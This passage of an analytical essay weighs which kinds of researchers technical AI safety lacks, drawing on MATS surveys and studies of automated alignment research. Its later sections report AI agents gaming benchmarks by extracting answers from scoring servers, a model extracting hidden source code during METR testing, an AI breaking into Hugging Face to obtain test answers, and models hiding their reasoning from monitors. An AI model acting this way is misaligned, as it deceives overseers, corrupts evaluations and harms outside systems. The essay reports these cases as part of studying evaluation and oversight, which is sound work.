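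One author replied that they had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organizations, because it depends on complicated questions of overall strategy, and that they hoped to say more later. This was reasonable, but it meant the report left out one of the main things Connectors do.

MATS alumni have started several organizations, including Apollo Research, which a former fellow said in a MATS survey would not exist without the program. No employer could have advertised the job of founding Apollo. But new organizations soon need staff, so some of the demand for Iterators exists only because someone founded an organization. An Apollo founder, who admitted to being biased, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to absorb the available talent.

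In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives founders less status than researchers, which drives potential founders away and slows the field's growth. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest and less evidence than he would have liked. A critic of the post agreed that many more people should start organizations but thought the arguments were weak. The critic thought the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems. Those founders sound like Connectors, whereas the founding track that MATS opened for autumn 2026 is for "entrepreneurial generalists".

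The CEO comparison works less well for larger employers. A frontier lab can pursue several agendas at once, so it has room for more than one person with big ideas. By late 2025, labs were asking for a mix of Connector and Iterator, so employers sometimes notice that they need people with ideas.

### What existing teams want and what the problem needs

The theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a broader objection on the forum LessWrong, where the report was originally titled *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. Benson-Tilsen thought the title confused the help that people working on alignment say they could use with what it would take to solve the problem.

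One answer is that people in the field make mistakes but still know more about it than anyone else. Benson-Tilsen replied that this depends on how well they understand how to turn effort into progress. He thought that a couple of years earlier, nearly all of the experts would have agreed that their own plans for alignment wouldn't work. People with a sound plan can say whom they need to carry it out, but if the plan is likely to fail, they may most need someone who would replace it, and few managers will advertise for that person.

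Kidd replied that the report described existing jobs and funding, not what should exist. MATS then changed the report's title to refer to the needs of safety teams. Another commenter asked whether it was anyone's main job to work out which positions the field should have, and doubted that staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder, had time for it.

Benson-Tilsen also worried that low demand for theorists sustains itself. He thought funders judge what matters by thousands of small signals from the people around them. Because most of those people work on current methods, a newcomer who wants to spend three years thinking about the core problem without a plan will struggle to get money. Few people then try, and funders can truthfully say they see few good candidates. Kidd doubted that money alone would fix this, because such newcomers would also need mentors and useful feedback. He thought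 agent foundations was particularly short of good mentors, so the field may lack supervisors even though it has hardly any employers to report the shortage.

Benson-Tilsen gives a good reason why employers could overlook a serious need for theorists. The argument doesn't show that more theorists would make progress, and the surveys can't show whether they would.

### Fifty Iterators and one or two Connectors

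One of the 2024 authors paraphrased a common request as 50 more Iterators, with 10 Amplifiers as their managers and only one or two Connectors. How many people of each type an employer wants is very weak evidence of how valuable each person is.

Suppose an organization hires 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one Connector. Each Amplifier supervises five Iterators. A supervised Iterator produces 1 unit of useful results a year, and an unsupervised one produces half a unit. The Connector finds better questions for the team, which makes everyone's results 20% more valuable. The organization produces 50 × 1.2 = 60 units a year.

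| Role | Number hired | Output lost if one leaves | Output gained from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | 50 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Amplifier | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Connector | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If an Amplifier leaves, five Iterators each do half as much, so output falls by 5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 3 units. If the Connector leaves, output falls by 10 units, from 60 to 50. The Connector role, which has the fewest people, is therefore worth the most per person, more than eight times as much as an Iterator.

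The last column is based on the assumption that a second Connector would add only another two percentage points, because the team already has plenty to do. A third might add half a point, or 0.25 units, which is less than one more Iterator would add even without supervision. So it would be sensible for this employer to ask for only one or two Connectors. But the third Connector might add another 10 units by leading a new organization, and no existing employer would count that value.

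The 20% figure is invented. If the Connector improved results by only 3%, they would be worth 1.5 units, slightly more than an Iterator, and the employer might make the same request. An employer who asks for one Connector presumably thinks that person is worth at least as much as another Iterator, but we can't infer from the request how much more.

Headcounts are still useful to a training program. If MATS trained ten Connectors for this organization, at least eight would have to work somewhere else. But a program also needs to know how many suitable people are already looking for work, because fifty vacancies with 200 good applicants are less of a shortage than one vacancy with none.

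### Whether another Iterator adds less than the last

The reader who objected that each extra person on a research direction adds less than the last gave interpretability as an example. If 100 people already work on it, they have probably done most of the easy experiments. The reader thought adding people could still be worthwhile if very capable AI is close and the field needs usable results fast.

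One author agreed in principle but would have raised the 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude. Even two orders of magnitude would make it 10,000 people, which is probably more than the whole field has. The author cited the large backlog of experiments that interviewees described across many agendas, and thought the case was strongest for Iterators experienced enough to design their own follow-up experiments. The author also thought job openings and funders' preferences were a decent guide to the field's gaps, which Benson-Tilsen disputes.

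A long backlog gives new people something to do, but researchers may learn less from the thousandth experiment than from the tenth. Such diminishing returns would make a big difference to the value of a Connector. Suppose that useful output grows with the square root of the number of people on an agenda. A hundred people on one agenda then produce 10 units, and one more person adds about 0.05. If a Connector opens a second, equally good agenda and the hundred people split evenly, the two groups produce about 14 units in total. The Connector has added about 4 units, roughly 80 times as much as another Iterator would.

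If output instead grows in proportion to the number of people, two groups of 50 produce no more than one group of 100, so the Connector is valuable only if the new agenda is better than the old one. The author's optimism about Iterators therefore also implies less need for new agendas. Someone who doubts that optimism should value Connectors more, whatever employers request.

### How far to trust the surveys

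The surveys have weaknesses even as a record of what employers want. MATS chose the organizations for its late 2025 interviews based on its own understanding of the field, and calls the result "not a quantitative study". Its 23 interviewees weren't a random sample, and its report doesn't give the percentage who named each need. Even with a random sample of that size, if 60% had named the same need, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 40% to 80%.

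Anonymity probably made people more candid, but it also makes the conclusions hard to challenge. The 2024 report ranked Iterators first at frontier labs. When a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that a manager was the team's most important hire, one of the report's authors replied that this didn't conflict with the findings. That may be right, since a lab has many teams. But without counts, readers can't tell how many exceptions it would take to change the ranking.

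MATS also trains the people it asks employers about, and the organizations it knows best are those likely to hire them. I see no sign that it shaped the findings to suit itself, and the 2024 interviews led it to favor Iterators in its own intake. Still, a survey by an organization with a different network might have found different needs. For example, Kairos and Constellation, which run other programs, named generalists as one of the field's largest talent gaps.

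A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* doubted that safety organizations can define their own needs, and thought this leads them to write the wrong job requirements. The commenter wanted surveys to include mature fields that have solved similar hiring problems. Asking more people within AI safety wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

Nobody at MATS formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up before publishing the later report. Teichman thought the three types still described people well, but that demand was shifting between them. He also thought past predictions were directionally correct, which is hard to assess because the 2024 interviewees hadn't agreed on a direction.

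### What employers do when they choose

Whom employers choose is better evidence than what they say they need, especially when someone later checks how those choices worked out. MATS has some such data because its mentors choose fellows and then rate their work.

Yams and colleagues suggested that if two applicants get the same score on a coding test, the one who finished faster is the stronger Iterator. One reader objected that such tests put too much weight on speed and capture only a small part of what makes a good engineer. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* later examined the test in three groups of applicants. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among admitted fellows, higher scores did not predict higher ratings from mentors, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

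MATS (2026) concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. This may go slightly too far, because mentors could rate only the people who got in. Applicants with poor scores had to be impressive in some other way to get in, which can hide the value of coding skill among those admitted. The result suggests that selecting harder on coding tests, as someone might do after hearing that employers want Iterators, wouldn't produce much better researchers, but it doesn't show that fellows who can't code would do just as well.

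Other information in the applications didn't help much either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the tested features combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three groups. For summer 2026, MATS tried a test of research taste. Its first part improved predictions of whom mentors would choose by about five percentage points, compared with one point for the coding test, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. The taste test's improvement could be due to chance, and mentors hadn't yet rated those fellows' performance.

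Mentors in different areas also chose people with different skills. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor of selection for interpretability projects, while software and soft skills mattered most for projects on controlling and overseeing AI. A single figure for how many Iterators the field needs doesn't show these differences.

### Where MATS alumni went

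If employers lack Iterators, Iterators should find jobs faster than equally experienced Connectors. The published surveys of MATS alumni come close to testing this, but they don't separate the two types.

In 2024, MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programs. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were researching alignment independently. Just over half had got past the first interview round for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

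A later group had a harder time finding jobs at safety organizations. MATS reported that by December 2024, 33% of the 36 fellows in the extension of its early 2024 program were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found work. Only 6%, or about two people, were at technical safety organizations. In interviews earlier that year, small technical safety organizations said they most wanted Iterators, and growing ones ranked Iterators second, after Amplifiers. Perhaps these fellows were mostly Connectors, or Iterators with too little experience, or preferred to work alone. We would need placement figures by type and experience to tell.

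MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses, but warned that people with successful careers were more likely to answer. Better placement figures would also have to count founders and independent researchers properly. Otherwise, they would measure only what existing employers want, and the CEO objection would apply again.

### Vacancies, pay and the output of teams

The time it takes to fill a job would help distinguish a real shortage from a long wish list. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that she had heard of a few organizations that struggled for a long time to find a leader. But she notes that a researcher may take over out of duty, which hides the problem from outsiders. Vacancy times could therefore make leaders look less scarce than they are.

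Pay is also hard to interpret. Every large technology company competes for excellent engineers, but few employers outside the field compete for people who are good at reasoning about misaligned superintelligence. An engineer could therefore earn more than a theorist who contributes more to alignment research. Resolution offers engineers and philosophers the same salary range, which is some evidence that at least one employer values the two similarly.

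The most useful evidence would come from comparing the output of teams with different mixes of people. One 2024 author guessed that a small mixed team would outdo thirty Iterators. A funder could test this by giving similar budgets to several teams of each kind, though it would also need a fair way to judge their work.

Counting papers wouldn't be fair. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found at least one publication for 31 of 33 alumni of one earlier group but 12 of 87 in the latest, mostly because the latest group had much less time to publish. Paper counts would also favor a team of thirty Iterators, who can finish many small experiments in a year. A Connector's best idea might take several years to prove useful, and much of the benefit could appear in other teams' papers.

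## Whether AI tools have moved the shortage from engineering to research taste

When employers told MATS in 2024 that they mostly wanted Iterators, researchers still wrote most of their own code. Anthropic's alignment team was still doing so at the start of 2025. About a year later, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, according to *Alignment is not solved* by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Leike adds that Claude could mostly run standard jobs such as fine-tuning and evaluations on its own, and that it read most of the transcripts, the records of what a model said and did in a test.

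In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a manager who would give up at most 25% thinks three people with the tools do as much as four without them, a gain of about 33% per person. For a manager who would give up at most 10%, the gain is about 11%.

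These are surprisingly small gains from tools that write nearly all the code. Perhaps writing code was never most of the job, or perhaps managers are reluctant to lose colleagues. The poll is also about a year old, and the models have improved a lot since. Leike doesn't say whether the managers would have let engineers go before other staff, which would have been more useful to know.

### How a small share of the work can become the limit

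Leike thinks his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste. He expects automated engineering to let the team do far more even if AI never gets good at those decisions. He is probably right about that, but taste could still become the bottleneck.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of them spent on judgement, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The other 90 hours shrink to 9, so the project takes 19 hours, and judgement is now about 53% of the work. The team finishes about five times as many projects as before, but even infinitely fast engineering could only raise that to ten times, because each project would still need 10 hours of judgement. Halving the time spent on judgement would have shortened the original project by 5%, but it shortens the 19-hour project by 26%.

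In general, if judgement starts as a share p of the work and everything else becomes k times faster, its new share is

p / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Leike doesn't say how small his "very small fraction" is. If judgement is 2% of the work, making everything else ten times faster raises its share to only 17%, and it doesn't reach half until everything else is about 50 times faster. So depending on the actual figure, taste could still be far from limiting a team like his.

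Time is also a poor measure of how much judgement a project takes. A reader replied to Leike that writing a new codebase involves dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting. An AI that writes the code makes those calls too. The 90 hours of "everything else" therefore include a lot of judgement that nobody counted, and people can't easily check it all.

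Leike suggests several ways to make up for models' weak research taste. A team could train models on examples of good research decisions. It could also let them try many ideas, including ones that a person with better taste would reject, and keep the interesting findings, an approach Anthropic has since tested. The models could also repeat the most interesting results many times.

### Nine AI agents and one score

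The test was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from April 2026 with Leike among its authors, measured success as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

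A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the best possible score, which is what it achieves when it trains on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and scored 0.23 on a task about which of two chat responses people prefer. They then set up nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results and a remote server that scored its attempts. After five days, or 800 hours of combined agent work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

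The agents didn't need good taste in the usual sense, because they could test an idea within hours and drop it if it failed. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues go further and call it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". They point out that an elegant method, such as modelling the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct, might do worse than a much plainer one.

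Some human direction helped. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed direction made results worse. Agents did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or when they started from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded principled but didn't work.

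The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks, but none of them had predicted these. They disqualified the entries they caught.

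The honest methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, lower than some others. The researchers suspect that they set up the production trial poorly.

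The people involved in the research picked an open problem with a clear score, built three sets of tests, removed patterns that agents could exploit and threw out the cheats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, underrates this work when he writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that once AI can propose its own research directions effectively, it will have removed "the only meaningful role a human played" in the research. Wen and colleagues seem to consider this work important, since they think the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations.

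### Human ideas and AI methods on the same benchmarks

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used problems much closer to everyday alignment work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. A separate check rejected methods that badly damaged the model's general abilities.

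For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to develop them. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

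The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could try again after every result. The scoring also disadvantaged anyone who couldn't iterate, because it combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

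The AI score was also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise shifted each score by about 3 points, the winner would typically look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues confirmed that, for all ten failures, the winning methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. But the comparison with people used the benchmarks the agents had been trying to improve on.

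On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. This compares the best method from each run with the average human proposal. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal between 60 and 70%. Both had the same core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. So at least one researcher had found essentially the right approach without running any experiments, and much of Claude's remaining lead could have come from refining it.

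In the part of the study most relevant to taste, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped a lot in April. The later agents were more capable and began by surveying the literature, and either change might explain the difference.

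The literature survey also gave all of these agents human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on a technique from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single test run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. The agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start on sycophancy, because experienced researchers have already published good starting points. For a failure that nobody has studied, the agents would have much less to borrow.

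The agents have also become better at improving large models. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The agents were optimizing the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the released model may be further ahead in ways the audit doesn't measure. Still, four months earlier, the one method Anthropic tried on a production model had made no detectable difference.

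All this depends on experiments being fast as well as easy to score. 150 half-hour attempts take 75 hours of training. If each took a week, running them one after another would take almost three years, and someone would have to choose which few to run. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. Taste would be valuable again for studying those failures, even with a perfect benchmark.

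### How often experts agree about a proposal

The agents in both studies mostly found out which ideas were good by trying them, so the studies provide little evidence about whether AI can judge ideas in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking AI models to predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

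Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues left out every comparison in which either researcher gave both proposals the same score, so each researcher had two possible answers and random choice would produce 50% agreement. The 328 comparisons are too few to distinguish 53% from 50%.

Leaving out ties hides some agreement. Almost three-quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so researchers must often have agreed that two proposals were about equally good. But when two researchers both saw a difference, they disagreed nearly half the time about which proposal was better.

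Discussion alone didn't fix this, as overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among researchers who had talked and reported strong confidence, at 68%. The benchmark uses only those confident judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, so the 77% describes how well experts agree on the easier cases. Nobody could build a similar test from the harder cases, because they have no agreed answer to compare a model's answer with.

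This is a problem for anyone who wants to fund or hire people with good taste, because two experienced interviewers might choose different people. But it doesn't show that taste is imaginary, because the researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal and sometimes judged work outside their own specialty. AI had also filtered the proposals for quality, which probably made them harder to tell apart. A test that mixed excellent proposals with terrible ones would have produced much more agreement.

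In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. AI tools could probably prevent many of these. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which more information might not resolve. In the largest group, 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize. Quick experiments could settle some of these, so automated engineering may reduce the need for some kinds of taste while increasing the need for others.

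The result for Fable 5 is also uncertain. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, so its score is subject to the same selection bias as the best of 150 methods, though to a lesser degree. Most of the other models did no better than chance. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, so a model with good but different taste could score poorly.

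Part of the gap looks fixable. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs written for different questions but on only 31% of pairs written for the same question. The models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on the same-question pairs to 47%, but there were only 18 of these pairs. More reasoning time also raised Fable 5's overall score from 48% to 60%.

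Predicting colleagues' preferences is only one meaning of taste, and nobody has run the 135 projects to see which would have taught us the most. A small blind trial in December 2025 came a bit closer to real decisions. Baig and colleagues added two AI-written proposals to those that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had submitted for a fellowship. The selectors weren't told, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. People had picked these two from 40, so even the middling result depended partly on human taste.

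### Real research tasks

Most research doesn't come with a benchmark or a pair of proposals to choose between. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and writing up findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best models met about 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement.

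The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Africa calls this step formalization and expected AI to help with it only modestly. One pilot experiment also supports the reader who told Leike that every part of research requires judgement. GPT-6 Astra capped responses at a length too short for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code had worked as written, but a competent researcher would have suspected the setup first.

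Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest overall, with 82% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for any plan to have AI generate many results and choose the best.

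Epoch isn't an alignment organization. A model that meets 82% of Epoch's requirements could save its staff a lot of time, but someone still has to find the 18% that the model didn't meet. An AI agent also works so fast that checking its output could take more of a supervisor's time than checking a junior employee's.

A clear score isn't always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and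 both overstated how new their methods were.

These results look much worse than those of Anthropic's agents, but the human baseline was much stronger. Wen and colleagues' agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, and Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been able to test. Epoch's agents had to match a method that had already proved good enough to publish, so this time the human result was the one selected for its success.

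The same test suggests that engineering isn't fully solved. Newer models that seemed to have learned the method from their training data still couldn't match the paper's results, and neither could Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Poor judgement may partly explain this, since Fable 5.1 gave up on the method after a few bad results. But it would probably be a mistake for an alignment team to let its engineers go because of Leike's post.

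The largest test of AI agents as scientists led to a similar assessment of their ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents were good at checking results when they could run the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected claims of their own before their studies came out. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less original than people's and still needed human guidance.

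### Which judgements AI can already make

AI can now replace much of the taste a team needs to choose a method, mostly with trial and error, when the problem has a trustworthy score, attempts take few resources and there is a literature to draw on. Researchers whose main strength is guessing which training method will reduce sycophancy are therefore less scarce than before, whereas people who say the shortage has moved to taste usually mean the opposite. AI can also produce many plausible research directions, but someone still needs to pick out the good ones.

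AI is much less reliable at judging untested proposals, turning a direction into a workable experiment, or recognizing that a surprising result comes from a bad setup. In both of Anthropic's studies, people decided which failures mattered and what would count as fixing them. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Nobody has shown that AI can make these decisions well, and errors in them are especially damaging because hundreds of automated attempts will then optimize the wrong thing.

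If designing evaluations is the new bottleneck, it takes more than taste. It requires theory and judgement to know what deception would look like in a model much more capable than today's. It also requires an engineer's alertness to how systems break, to notice, for example, that an agent can extract the answers from a scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. Two specialists could probably do this together, but neither an excellent programmer with no interest in alignment nor a theorist who never looks at the code would be much help alone.

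## How the scarce skill differs between research agendas

A skill can be scarce in one alignment research agenda and plentiful in another. People on all sides of this debate tend to talk about alignment as if it were one kind of work, and part of their disagreement comes from having different agendas in mind. Andy Jones was thinking of experiments on large models, Africa of a team with several theory-heavy agendas, and Shah of a team that had to get its work into Gemini.

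### Interpretability after the turn to practical tools

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain everything that goes on inside a model, and the heavy engineering behind *Scaling Monosemanticity* served that goal. The team has since moved far from that goal and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that people are losing the ability to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone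 has to find out why and explain it to the public.

This probably changes who the team needs. An investigator starts from a single incident, comes up with several explanations, and works out which evidence would distinguish them. That work suits an Iterator who has good judgement and writes clearly, and it requires less of the engineering needed to train a very large autoencoder.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn earlier. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the team's leader, described how Anthropic researchers tried to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can make it behave better than it otherwise would.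 Simple steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. If that happens often, a team gains more from people who try the simple method first than from people who can build the most sophisticated one.

Google DeepMind's advert for a new applied interpretability subteam, apparently posted in early 2025, shows what this meant for hiring. The ideal candidate had experience in machine learning engineering and had done some hands-on interpretability research. About half the job would be new research and half implementing existing methods. If a method based on a model's internals couldn't beat something as basic as changing the model's standing instructions, the team was supposed to find a different problem. The advert also warned of tedious engineering and much less autonomy than in a PhD, and discouraged people with idiosyncratic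 research ideas from applying.

One of the subteam's main tools was the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations x and calculates

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A student can train a probe quickly. Using one on a deployed model takes more thought. Imagine a probe that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The team then has to decide whether a slower second check can sort through the alarms, and whether a plain text filter would have done as well.

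Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The field therefore still needs research on methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by researchers from several companies, nonprofits and universities, covers problems with the methods themselves and with using them for monitoring and auditing. A team that hired only practical people could lack better tools within a few years.

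### Auditors and the companies they audit

Evaluators test what models can do and how they behave, and auditors check what companies say about their models and safety measures. The clearest complaint about hiring comes from Beth Barnes, who ran the early debate experiments at OpenAI and left in 2022 to found METR, which does both kinds of work.

Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow several times over but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally.

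A job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advert gives a salary range of $285,548 to $503,116. METR posted the advert on March 10, and it was still up on June 12. The job may have been hard to fill, or METR may have left a general advert up after each hire because it wanted to multiply in size. The job was on-site in Berkeley and open only to people in the United States, so METR, like Anthropic in 2021, was excluding some people who could do the work.

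The top salary is about the same as in Anthropic's newer advert for alignment researchers. Chris Painter, METR's president, pointed out that METR can't offer company shares, although its pay is similar. He thought more employees of AI companies might join if there were clear regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people who could fill the shortage of auditors already work for the companies that METR audits, so training beginners wouldn't help much. Regulation could also make the shortage worse at first, because a law requiring outside audits, such as one US bill under discussion at the time, would create a lot of new work.

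Even one audit takes a lot of labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. At that pace, one team could finish four such assessments a year.

The team also had to interpret ambiguous evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence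 that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Hiring more auditors wouldn't have made that evidence public, but the redactions make the auditors' judgement more important because outsiders can't check their reasoning.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Eleven people contributed to that update, a number equal to nearly a third of METR's staff in August. Timing human experts on METR's tasks also becomes more expensive as models improve and the tasks get longer. Two experts who each attempt 30 one-hour tasks need 60 hours in total, but with 100-hour tasks they need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

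Models also cheat, and an evaluator who only knows how to write good test questions would be badly prepared for this. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, the model cheated repeatedly, including by extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test.

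METR seems to have drawn that conclusion too. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post very hostile to METR, quotes its September 2026 advert for a digital forensics specialist. The job included acquiring and preserving evidence and building AI pipelines that "triage transcripts, cluster behaviors, flag deception". According to the same post, METR had just admitted that its own analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages in one investigation, often failed to highlight the important findings, and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating. That admission is decent evidence that AI can't yet replace an experienced investigator.

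Auditing mostly needs engineers who think like security investigators and can weigh conflicting evidence. This takes both engineering and taste, along with some theory about why a model might deceive its testers, but little mathematics.

### Debate needs good rules and a working training run

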